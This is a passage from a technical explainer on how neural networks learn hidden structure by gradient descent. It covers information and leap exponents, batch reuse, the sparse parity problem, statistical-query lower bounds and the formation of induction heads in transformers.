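| 3 | x³ − 3x | 0.0001 | d² | 100 million |
| 4 | x² exp(−x²) | 0.000001 | d³ | 1 trillion |

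The last example comes from a list of exponents in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026). The counts leave out constants, so they show how the number of examples grows, not how many a particular run would need. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), smoothing the loss before descending it reduces the number to about dᵖᐟ², which for p = 3 is again a million examples.

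The early search uses almost all of the examples. Once the overlap has reached any fixed value, such as 0.1, about *d* more examples complete the alignment, whatever the exponent. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated x³ − 3x with d = 3,000 and 90 million examples. Runs from random starts used nearly all of the data to reach a sizeable overlap, while runs that began at an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million examples.

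The lower bound for *p* of 3 or more assumes small steps and a weight vector rescaled to length 1 after each one. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, drop the rescaling and allow much larger steps, and still find that about dᵖ⁻¹ examples are necessary. Their result also covers deep networks if the first layer is much narrower than *d* and rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. The proof shows why noise does little to help find the hidden direction. While the gradient's push toward that direction is weak, noisy updates lengthen the weight vector about equally in all *d* directions, so its overlap with any one of them stays near 1/√d.

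### Wrong signs and many neurons

Half of all random starts have a negative overlap. This does not matter when p = 1, because the push is still positive at zero and moves the overlap past zero. It does not matter for x² either, because a negative overlap moves towards −1, and x² gives the same labels for θ and −θ.

With p = 3, the starting sign matters a great deal because the push is proportional to *m*² and so is positive on both sides of zero. A neuron that starts at +0.01 speeds up as it moves away from zero, while one that starts at −0.01 slows down as it approaches zero and, under the population gradient, never crosses it. Ben Arous and colleagues expect that noise can help such runs escape if it varies enough along the hidden direction. If it doesn't, a run that starts at exactly zero can stay there for ever.

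A network with many neurons avoids the problem more reliably. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output weight reverses the push on its overlap. For x³ − 3x, the overlap grows in size if it starts with the same sign as the output weight. About half of the neurons start with matching signs, and the chance that none of 20 neurons do is about one in a million.

Width also improves the best starting overlap, but this helps less. At p = 3 and d = 10,000, the population gradient would bring the best of a thousand neurons to full overlap in about 26 units of time instead of 99. For quadratic targets with noise-free labels, Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated that even an infinitely wide network needs at best a sixth of the training a single neuron does, and the training needed still grows as d log d. When they compared their equations with and without batch noise, from the same start at d = 3,000,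 the time to escape the flat region hardly changed. So for p = 2, the small initial overlap is enough to explain the escape without a random walk.

Adding more neurons of the same kind does not help if their function has the wrong form. Ben Arous and colleagues consider a neuron whose function differs from the one that produced the labels. If its quadratic coefficient has the opposite sign to the target's, zero overlap with the hidden direction becomes a local minimum. The gradient then pushes the neuron back toward zero overlap, and training does not reach a substantial overlap in any number of steps that is polynomial in *d*. If the neuron is linear and the target is x² − 1, the expected loss is the same in every direction, so its gradient is zero and the weights move at random.

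### Finding several directions in turn

A circuit with several parts needs several directions, and the cost then depends on whether some of them are useful before the others exist. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four unknown coordinates out of *d*, each equal to +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃z₄  and  z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

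In the first case, knowing three of the four coordinates doesn't help predict the label. The gradient pushes a neuron towards z₁ with a strength proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other three. Each of those weights starts at about 1/√d, so with d = 10,000 the initial push is about one millionth of full strength.

The second target is a staircase. Its first term makes z₁ useful alone, so the weight on z₁ grows at once. The term z₁z₂ then pushes the weight on z₂ in proportion to the weight on z₁, which is no longer small, and the later terms do the same for z₃ and z₄. One-pass training needs about *d* examples for the staircase and about *d*³ for the lone product, although the staircase contains that product as its last term. This is a precise version of the evolutionary explanation that Nanda and colleagues considered, in which each part is useful before the next one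 appears.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network, with the same settings, on the product of 10 of its 30 input coordinates and on the ten-step staircase ending in that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no measurable progress on the product alone. On the staircase, it learned the terms from shortest to longest, ending with the ten-way product it could not learn in isolation.

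Real targets may have some steps missing, and the 2023 paper measures the gaps with a quantity called the leap. Suppose that training learns a target's terms one after another, in whichever order keeps the steps smallest. The leap *L* is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term brings in. The staircase has leap 1 and the four-way product leap 4. The target

z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

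also has leap 4, because its last term brings in four coordinates that the earlier terms do not contain. The number of examples needed grows as dᴸ⁻¹, or as *d* when the leap is 1. The total number of parts matters far less than how many of them training must find at once.

A single intermediate use can therefore make an infeasible search merely slow. A target that is just the product of six coordinates has leap 6 and needs about d⁵ examples, which is 10²⁰ for d = 10,000. Adding the product of the first three of those coordinates to the target lowers the leap to 3 and the number of examples needed to about d², or 100 million.

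Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 300 neurons on a target with *d* = 100 whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, each term containing the one before. The test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network found the first term after roughly *d* steps, the next two after plateaus of about *d*³ steps each, and the last after a plateau of about *d*⁴. These times match leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The final leap took longest even though the network had already found nine of the fourteen coordinates.

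The general rule is a conjecture. The proof covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs. It assumes that the layers are trained one at a time and that the size of the weights is limited, although the simulation used neither modification. For a plain product, the theorem guarantees growth only if the neuron's output weight and its starting weights on the relevant coordinates multiply to the right sign, which happens half the time. When the target has three such terms in sequence, the condition must hold for each of them, so about one neuron in eight qualifies. A single neuron would usually not qualify, but a network of 300 would have dozens that do.

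Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound also applies here. Suppose the target is a product of *p* smooth, bounded, zero-mean functions, each depending on a different one of *p* perpendicular hidden directions. Its information exponent is then *p*, so each additional factor multiplies the number of examples needed by about *d*.

### Seeing the same examples again

These figures all assume that training uses each example once. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that repeated passes over the same data could lower the exponent only to about L/2. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). For a large class of targets, two gradient steps on the same batch, whose size is proportional to *d*, produce an overlap that does not shrink as *d* grows.

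Reuse helps because the first step leaves a trace of every example in the weights. If the neuron starts with almost no output, the gradient on an example is roughly the label times the input, so the step adds a small multiple of y·x to *w*. When the same example returns, the neuron's response w·x includes that multiple of *y* times x·x, so it depends on the label. This term is large enough to matter because x·x is about *d*, while the product of two different inputs is only about √d. The second gradient depends on the response through the neuron's nonlinearity, so it contains terms in which *x* is multiplied by y², y³ and higher powers. The response to a fresh example contains no such information about its label, because the example wasn't used in the first step.

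For y = z³ − 3z, where *z* is the hidden quantity, the average of z·y is zero, so the label has no direct correlation with the hidden direction. The average of z·y³ is

945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, and repeated gradient steps on the same batch have this effect without any change to the loss. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, Dandi and colleagues found that a single ReLU neuron had a clear overlap with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch, but none after one-pass training with fresh batches.

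*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent obtainable by applying any function to the label. For polynomials it is at most 2, however high the original information exponent. It is 2 if the polynomial is even, meaning that it gives the same value for z and −z, and 1 otherwise.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a guarantee about the finished network. It proves that a two-layer network trained on each batch twice can learn any single-index polynomial to low error with about *d* examples, up to powers of log d. No method could use many fewer, since θ alone contains *d* unknown numbers. For x³ − 3x at d = 10,000, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 100 million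 to the order of 10,000, up to logarithmic factors and constants.

The proof uses a specially designed training procedure that trains the layers separately, gives the neurons random polynomial nonlinearities and averages successive weights to keep training stable. The share of neurons that meet the proof's conditions shrinks exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. Lee and colleagues also ran a more ordinary experiment, training 1,024 ReLU neurons on the third Hermite polynomial with plain gradient descent and reusing one batch for 16,384 steps. The network reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*. When the same network was trained in one pass, it did not find the direction even with on the order of *d*² examples.

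It is less clear how much of this applies to language models, which are often trained on most of their data only once. Dandi and colleagues argue that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass effectively repeats much of the data. The argument is plausible but heuristic, and their simulations use independent random inputs.

### Barriers that reuse leaves in place

Even targets remain somewhat harder. If f(z) = f(−z), every function of the label is also even and has zero correlation with z, so no transformation can lower the exponent below 2. This is why Dandi and colleagues found no overlap for the fourth Hermite polynomial after any fixed number of steps. But learning even targets takes only a little longer, because with an exponent of 2 the overlap grows exponentially from its initial value. Lee and colleagues' procedure learns them in about d log d steps.

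Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, found that using all the data at every step does not remove the last factor of log d for x², at least with a loss that rewards only the correlation between output and label. A few examples with very large labels dominate the gradient, and the weights turn towards those examples instead of θ. When they capped x² at large values, full-batch training found the direction with about d examples, while one-pass training still needed about d log d. The extra factor is a modest slowdown, since log d is about 9 at d = 10,000.

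Symmetries between several directions cause a similar problem. For the product z₁z₂z₃ of normally distributed coordinates, reversing the signs of z₁ and z₂ together leaves the label unchanged but reverses z₁. So no function of the label can correlate with z₁ or, by the same argument, with z₂ or z₃. Dandi and colleagues report that when the target was the sum of the same even function applied to two coordinates, their network found the sum of the two directions but could not separate them in any fixed number of steps. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to targets with several directions and proves that transforming the labels never increases the leap, though symmetries like these limit how far it can fall.

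Some functions keep a high exponent under every transformation. None is a polynomial, but smooth examples exist for any generative exponent. When that exponent is *k*, Lee and colleagues' procedure needs about *d* to the power (*k* − 1) samples. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that efficient methods may also need far more data than the problem requires in principle when label noise is high and the target is symmetric, even with a generative exponent of 2.

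A low information exponent doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Barzilai and Shamir examine the target sin(u·x), where the unknown vector *u* has length √d. Its information exponent is 1, but the function oscillates so fast that the positive and negative contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, leaving a gradient that is nonzero but exponentially small in *d*. They prove that one-pass training of a two-layer network makes almost no progress in any polynomial number of steps, even if every neuron is a sine and the layer is very wide.

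Transforming the label also doesn't help when the label can take only two values, because any function of such a label y can be written as a + by. A single product of ±1 coordinates is such a label, and its cube, for example, equals the label itself.

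## Sparse parity: a signal too faint to see in the loss

Computer scientists call a product of ±1 numbers a parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of *n* random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The *k* positions are the same in every example, and the learner has to find them. This target has leap *k*, so finding some of the positions doesn't improve the learner's predictions until it has found them all.

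With k = 4, as in the earlier four-way product, knowing three of the positions does not help predict the label, because the fourth bit makes it +1 and −1 equally often. The product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if the set contains three of the right four, or all four and an extra one. As Barak and colleagues put it, a learner who tests subsets by their correlation with the label cannot tell one wrong subset from another.

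Sparse parity is hard to learn even when the examples contain enough information to identify the correct subset. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible subsets, and each wrong one predicts any given label correctly with probability one half. Twenty examples are usually enough to rule out all the wrong subsets, if the learner has time to check every one.

Unlike a learner who tests one subset at a time, a neuron starts with some weight on every input. Its output is a nonlinear function of all the bits, and it correlates weakly with many products of them at once.

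### How the gradient picks out the right bits

Barak and colleagues begin with a single ReLU neuron whose *n* weights all start at 1. The loss on each example is minus the label times the output, so it falls when the two agree in sign. The neuron's output changes with the weight wᵢ at the rate xᵢ when w·x is positive, so that the neuron is on, and not at all when it is off. The population gradient on wᵢ is therefore

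gᵢ = −E[ y xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0) ],

where the last factor is 1 when the inputs add up to a positive number and 0 otherwise.

If position *i* is relevant, *y* already contains xᵢ. Since xᵢ² = 1, y·xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If position *i* is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient on a relevant weight therefore measures how strongly the neuron's switching on and off correlates with a product of k − 1 bits, while for an irrelevant weight the product has k + 1 bits.

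With all weights equal and *n* odd, the neuron switches on when most of the bits are +1, so it computes their majority vote. The vote correlates with each single bit, because that bit sometimes decides the outcome. With 31 bits, the other 30 tie 14 per cent of the time, so the correlation is 0.14. The vote also correlates with products of three bits (with magnitude 0.005) and of five (0.00055). The correlation shrinks as the product includes more bits, so the relevant weights receive a larger gradient than the irrelevant ones.

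For n = 31, the exact formula for the majority function gives these sizes:

| *k* | Gradient on a relevant weight | Gradient on an irrelevant weight | Examples at which the sampling error equals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.000055 | 10 million |

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with products of bits are its Fourier coefficients. They prove that the gap for the majority vote is of order n to the power −(k − 1)/2. The sampling error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to identify the relevant positions.

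Sparse parity gives a weak gradient. The partner of each relevant bit is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, and the output of a neuron that gives some weight to every input bit is already slightly correlated with that product. This correlation hardly affects the loss. For n = 31 and k = 4, one step along the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the expected loss by about three millionths.

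When *k* is odd, the trace in the gradient can disappear completely. Reversing all the input bits reverses a majority vote but leaves the product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the two have zero correlation. For odd *k* above 1, both *k* − 1 and *k* + 1 are even, so every weight has a zero gradient. Bias terms, which shift the point at which a neuron switches on, break this symmetry. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks failed on odd *k* without them.

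### From one gradient to a trained network

A single ReLU neuron cannot compute the product, so the proof that training works uses a layer of them. The proof assumes that *k* is even and that every weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The gradient on a relevant weight still has the size given above, but its sign depends on the starting signs of the other *k* − 1 relevant weights. The proof relies on neurons whose relevant weights all start with the right sign, and about one neuron in 2ᵏ meets this condition. The width must therefore grow exponentially with *k*, but it need not grow with *n*.

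The first training step uses a batch of about nᵏ examples, enough to estimate the gradient accurately. It also applies weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, strongly enough to remove the starting weights and leave only the gradient. For n = 31 and k = 4, the weight on each relevant bit is then about nine times as large as the weight on each irrelevant one, so the neuron responds mainly to the sum of the four relevant bits. That sum determines the label, which is +1 when the sum is 4, 0 or −4, and −1 when it is 2 or −2. The remaining steps train the output weights to combine neurons with different biases to produce this alternating pattern.

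Networks in practice learn from much smaller batches. To cover these, Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, each over its own group of n/k inputs, with one relevant bit in every group. The population gradient is zero on all the irrelevant weights. On the relevant weight of one group, it is proportional to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. If these weights share a common value *v*, suitable units of time give

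dv/dt = vᵏ⁻¹,

which has the same form as the equation for a small overlap with a hidden direction.

The result is again a long plateau. With k = 4, groups of 100 inputs and all weights starting at 1, the network spends about 96 per cent of its training time making errors on more than 49 per cent of examples. The relevant weight in each group grows from the start, but the other 99 weights mask its effect until it reaches about 5. The proof for SGD allows any batch size, including a single example, and gives a training time of order (n/k)²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, up to logarithmic factors. It requires a suitable learning rate schedule and a positive starting product of the relevant weights, which half of all random starts have.

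### What ordinary training achieved

The experiments covered far more settings than the proofs. Barak and colleagues used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and drew fresh examples at every step. Their 15 architecture settings included two-layer networks of 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activation functions, and a network that multiplies weighted sums. They tested each architecture setting with 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions.

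In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100 per cent accuracy on a test batch of 8,192 examples within 100,000 steps. That is a low threshold, so the result shows that ordinary training can cross this barrier from many kinds of start, but not that every run will. Failures were rare with larger batches. Networks with only *k* neurons, the minimum that can represent the product, needed batches of at least 16. A small transformer also needed batches of at least 16, as well as the Adam optimiser.

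On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent that increased with *k*. This is surprising at first, because nothing in the networks or their random starting weights favours functions of only a few inputs. A search through all possible weight settings would take time exponential in *n*, whatever the value of *k*.

### Evidence against random search

In most of these runs, the loss shows no visible progress for a long time and then drops suddenly, as it would in a random search. A search that tried one subset of size *k* after another could also take about nᵏ steps. Barak and colleagues tested the random-search explanation in several ways.

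If training were a random search, a run would be as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, and about 67,000 out of a million runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that succeeded near the start. Every run needed a substantial minimum number of steps, as we would expect if each step built on earlier ones.

They also repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches. The loss curves stayed close together, whereas different starting weights produced very different waiting times. If batch noise had driven the search, changing the batches should have mattered most. This fits the explanation that small fixed correlations at the start determine how long the signal takes to grow.

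A third comparison varied the network's width, up to three million neurons, on inputs of up to 50 bits with k = 3. The waiting time stopped falling once the network was fairly wide, and the main benefit of more neurons was fewer exceptionally slow runs. This is evidence against neurons searching independently, since a thousand times as many neurons would then find the answer about a thousand times sooner.

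The weights provide more direct evidence. In the theory, a relevant weight drifts at a steady rate, so its total change eventually exceeds the change caused by noise. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau in a way that clearly differed from training on random labels. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

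Whether this progress shows in the error depends on the network. In wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power *k*, the error on the same target fell from the beginning, and it fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. The plateau therefore comes from how most architectures turn weights into predictions.

### Layers that have to learn together

In the examples so far, the parts are weights in a single layer. Barak and colleagues also built a case in which the part and its partner are two layers of a network, and in which either layer alone is useless. The neurons square their input, so two relevant bits give

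(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂.

A first-layer neuron can therefore compute the product of two bits. After suitable shifts and rescaling, a neuron in the second layer can combine two such products:

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Two neurons in the first layer and one in the second are enough to represent a parity of four bits.

Some training methods build a network one layer at a time, training each layer to predict the label before adding the next. Here this approach fails at the first layer. A squaring neuron can produce only products of up to two bits, and these are uncorrelated with the label, which is a product of four. The population gradient on the first layer is exactly zero for every setting of its weights, so a larger batch would not help. Even a first layer that already computed x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ would predict no better than chance.

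When both layers train together, the gradient on the first passes through the second. This adds further factors of the input to the gradient, so its average no longer has to be zero. The tiny network, with two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, learned parities of up to four bits among 10, 20 or 30 inputs within 20,000 steps from all ten random starts. A network with one more layer learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps and some of seven and eight bits within 500,000. Networks with too few layers to represent the target failed.

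The result contradicts a principle that Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2019, that deep networks succeed only where shallow ones already do fairly well. The evidence comes from small experiments, and Barak and colleagues have no theory of how fast the layers grow together. But the example shows that a part with a zero gradient when trained alone can form jointly with the part it works with, starting from ordinary random weights.

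### Where the slowdown becomes a practical wall

Parities become much harder to learn as *k* grows. With n = 1,000, there are 166 million possible subsets for k = 3 and about 2.6 × 10²³ for k = 10. A general lower bound implies that gradient descent cannot avoid most of this increase in difficulty if it works only with imprecise averages.

The bound applies to statistical-query methods, which never use individual examples directly. Such a method chooses a function of the input and the label and receives its average over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Each entry in a large-batch gradient is roughly such an average, with sampling error corresponding to τ.

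The argument uses the fact that different products of bits are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of any one query (scaled to lie between −1 and 1) with all possible products add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² products can therefore have a correlation above τ with the query. If the true product is not among them, the query may return the same answer as it would for purely random labels, and that answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 subsets, so for n = 1,000 and k = 10 a method needs on the order of 10¹⁹ queries. At a constant tolerance, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to nᵏ.

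The bound follows from these correlations alone, without any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. It is also consistent with the positive results. *Learning High-Degree Parities*, by Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), cites a proof that ordinary two-layer networks need only the nᵏ⁻¹ examples expected for leap *k*, up to logarithmic factors. Each example contributes to the gradient on *n* or more weights, so the total work is again about nᵏ.

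Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 what the same mathematics implies for gradients. At any fixed setting of the weights, the part of a gradient entry that depends on the hidden subset is a correlation between the label and some function of the input. If that function has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ possible parities add up to 1, so they average 1/2ⁿ. For n = 100, a typical correlation is about 10⁻¹⁵. When a program adds terms of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors are tens of millions of times larger than that. The gradients for almost all hidden subsets are therefore practically identical, so training can't use them to find the right subset.

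Sparse parities have fewer candidates to average over, so the correlations are larger, but with n = 1,000 and k = 10 a typical correlation is still at most about 2 × 10⁻¹². Distinguishing it from sampling error takes on the order of 10²³ examples. A different architecture or starting distribution can raise the correlation for some subsets only by lowering the total available for the others. Small random correlations are almost always present, but for a product of many specific parts they can be too small for any feasible computation to use.

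In practice, training slowed down earlier than the bound requires. Barak and colleagues found that the waiting time grew with a worse exponent on larger inputs than on small ones. They suspect that noisy steps move the weights away from their starting values before training has used enough data to identify the relevant bits, so later gradients no longer carry the same signal. The analysis of hidden directions supports this, because for exponents of 3 or more the largest safe step size shrinks as the dimension grows, and these runs kept the step size constant. But moving the weights does not always hurt, since the Fourier gap of a sine-shaped neuron grew during training.

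Training repeatedly on a limited set of examples can reduce the amount of data needed. With weight decay, a network of 100 neurons learned parities from far fewer than nᵏ distinct examples. It first memorised its training set and only much later began to predict new examples correctly. Too much weight decay prevented it from fitting even the training set.

### Noisy labels and the algorithms of 2026

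The query bound does not cover SGD with very small batches, which has access to individual examples. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden bits quickly for any *k*. Abbe and colleagues note that a specially constructed network can make small-batch SGD carry out such an algorithm, but nothing suggests that ordinary networks do this. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49 per cent of the labels at random, which makes Gaussian elimination fail and, at 49 per cent, shrinks the useful gradient to a fiftieth of its size. A network of 100 neurons still identified the three relevant bits out of 50.

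A separate conjecture, proposed by Michael Alekhnovich in 2003, would close the loophole for noisy labels if true. It says that learning a sparse parity is hard for every algorithm once the labels contain even a little random noise. In its current form, it says that the time must grow as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm does better when *k* is small compared with *n*. Unlike the query bound, the conjecture is unproved, and a faster algorithm could refute it.

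Several hardness assumptions were overturned in 2026. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) discusses the new algorithms, which count solutions to logical formulas and do not solve noisy parities. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that breaks certain structured lattice problems used in cryptography, which are also a different family from noisy parities.

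The closest advance concerns noisy *k*-XOR, where the sparsity is in the equations instead of the solution. Each equation involves only *k* bits, but the hidden solution can involve any number of them. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, extends the range in which fast algorithms work, but only when noise is low. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) still assumes a version of the sparse-solution conjecture. The conjecture thus appears not to have been refuted during the year, and the query bound does not depend on it.

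### Two random starts for the same target

A parity of all *n* bits requires no search for the right subset because there is only one candidate. The query bound therefore does not apply, and a method that guessed the full product would be right. Abbe and colleagues show that gradient descent can still succeed or fail on this target depending on the distribution of the starting weights.

The initialization that works sets each first-layer weight to +1 or −1 at random. Each neuron multiplies every input bit by its weight and adds the results. If *m* of the n results are −1, their sum is n − 2m and their product is (−1)ᵐ, so the sum determines the product. The label equals this product, up to a sign that depends only on the neuron's weights. Each neuron's sum therefore already determines the label, which changes sign each time the sum changes by 2.

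A ReLU follows this alternation poorly, but the bend at zero gives it a small correlation with the label. For n = 100, the average of the neuron's output times the label has magnitude about 0.04, and it shrinks only as 1/√n. Training can add up these small contributions from many neurons. Abbe and colleagues prove that with about n⁴ neurons, a single step of full-batch gradient descent on the output weights gives perfect accuracy. About n² neurons are enough with a cap on each neuron's output.

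When the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution instead, they differ in size. Flipping one bit might change the weighted sum by 0.2 and flipping another by 3, so the sum no longer shows how many bits have flipped. The correlation with the label becomes exponentially small in *n*.

To prove that training fails, Abbe and colleagues compare the population gradient on the real labels with the gradient on labels drawn by coin flips. They define the gradient alignment as the average squared distance between the two gradients. If it is exponentially small, even slight noise in the gradients makes training on the real labels almost indistinguishable from training on random ones. They prove that it is exponentially small when the starting weights are normally distributed and the parity covers at least half the bits. A two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size then stays at chance level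 for any polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that the loss measures only the correlation between output and label, and that the noise in each gradient is at least some inverse power of *n*.

The same algorithm with the same loss succeeds from the ±1 start, so the difference comes entirely from the random weights. Adding normally distributed noise to the ±1 weights does no harm if its size is at most of order 1/n. Abbe and colleagues show that the hidden layer's gradient alignment is again exponentially small when the noise is above some constant size, but they don't determine what happens between these two sizes.

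The form of the random starting weights matters less when the parity is sparse. Barak and colleagues succeeded with ±1, uniform and normally distributed starting weights, and in numerical checks on 15-bit inputs, uniform and normal weights often had Fourier gaps about as large as the majority vote's. With three or four relevant bits, a random neuron needs a usable correlation with a product of only two or three other relevant bits. With a hundred relevant bits, that product has 99 bits, and the exact form of the random start determines whether the correlation is small or exponentially small.

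## Induction heads in transformers

In the parity tasks, random starting weights gave each neuron a faint trace of its missing partner. Attention heads get such traces more reliably, because an untrained head outputs an average of everything that came before. These traces matter for the best-studied pair of partners in language models, two attention heads that together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

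Researchers call the later of the two heads an induction head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads produce most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights.

### The circuit on six tokens

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text. At first, this vector describes only the token there and its place in the sequence. An attention head compares each position with itself and all earlier ones and gives each pair a score. For each position, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the vector at the current position. A position "attends to" another if it gives that position a large weight.

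Suppose the text so far is K T D R B D, and the right continuation is R. In an early layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one directly before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at R then records both R and the token before it, D. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final D with these records of preceding tokens. Only the position of R matches, so the head attends to R and copies it to the output.

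The induction head cannot find R without the previous-token head. Nanda and colleagues used random sequences with one repeated stretch, in which the previous-token head is useful only to the induction head. Ordinary training still produced both heads.

### An untrained head as a faint partner

Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. An attention head whose scores are all zero therefore outputs the plain average of the tokens so far, and this average contains the previous token. In the six-token example, D makes up the following share of the average at each position:

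| Position | K | T | D | R | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of D in the average | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

If a second-layer head begins by matching the final D very weakly against these averages, its attention shifts towards positions where the share of D is above the mean of 0.19. The share at R is 0.25, so R gains attention. If the model's probability for a token equals the attention the token receives, the gradient on the matching strength has the right sign from the start.

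The signal is blurred, since the two Ds gain more attention than R does and B gains a little. It exists because tokens can't attend to later tokens. D is missing from every average before its own position and makes up a shrinking share of the averages after it, so its share is larger at the position directly after it than at any later position until D occurs again. Long contexts are harder because the previous token makes up less of the average, only a thousandth at position 1,000.

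Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, analyzed the opposite case, calculating the gradient on the first layer while the second is still weak. In the simplest version of their task, each sequence has its own random table of which token tends to follow which. The model has to estimate this table from the sequence and use it to predict what follows the last token. The last token is drawn at random, independently of the one before it, so here too a previous-token head is useless on its own.

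Let zᵢ be the total attention that position *i* gives, in the first layer, to tokens equal to the last one. In the six-token example, zᵢ at R was 1/4. The second layer scores position *i* as βzᵢ, where β is its matching strength. When β is small, the weight that position *i* receives in the second layer is about

(1/T)[1 + β(zᵢ − z̄)],

where *T* is the number of tokens and z̄ is the average of all the zᵢ. The first layer's attention affects the output only through the term that contains β. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero when β is zero, and otherwise proportional to β.

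This gradient points in the right direction even when it is tiny. Apart from factors that come from softmax, the push on the attention from position *i* to position *j* is β times a number gᵢⱼ, which measures how well the tokens at *j* and *i* fit the sequence's own table. If *j* comes directly before *i*, gᵢⱼ equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a standard measure of their dependence. It is smaller for every other *j* because an earlier token carries information about token *i* only through the tokens between them, and some is lost at each step.

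In a two-symbol example, each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.75 in half of the sequences and differs from it with probability 0.75 in the other half. Then gᵢⱼ is 0.25 for the previous token, zero for the token two places back, and 0.0625 for the token three places back. The zero arises because the contributions from the two kinds of sequence cancel. The previous token therefore gets a push four times as strong as the next strongest.

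If β starts below zero, the formula changes sign and the first layer learns to attend less to the previous token. The six-token example suggests that this opposing gradient is temporary, because the untrained averages push a small β upwards whatever its sign. Mismatched phases in modular addition also produce a temporary opposing gradient.

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent builds the circuit if it trains the first layer and then the second. On the order of T² log T / (ηβ) steps are enough to train the first layer, where η is the learning rate, so halving β doubles this number. In the two-part product V = 4pq, halving both starting sizes added only about 18 steps to the wait, because the two parts grew together. The proof holds the second layer fixed while the first one learns, so growth in the second layer cannot strengthen the first layer's gradient. The proof shows that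 this gradient points in the right direction, but it probably overstates how much a small β slows ordinary training.

In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all parts of a two-layer network together, starting the attention scores and the output matrix at zero, and the network still found the circuit. LoRA could never leave a start with both of its matrices at zero, but this network could because softmax turns zero scores into equal attention, which still passes on an average of the tokens. They also tried data in which each token depends on some arbitrary earlier token instead of the previous one. Over 20 such patterns, the trained first layer gave the right token 84 per cent of its attention on average. When each token depended on several earlier ones, the network needed several heads, which had to start from small random weights because identical heads would have stayed identical.

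### Supplying one part during training

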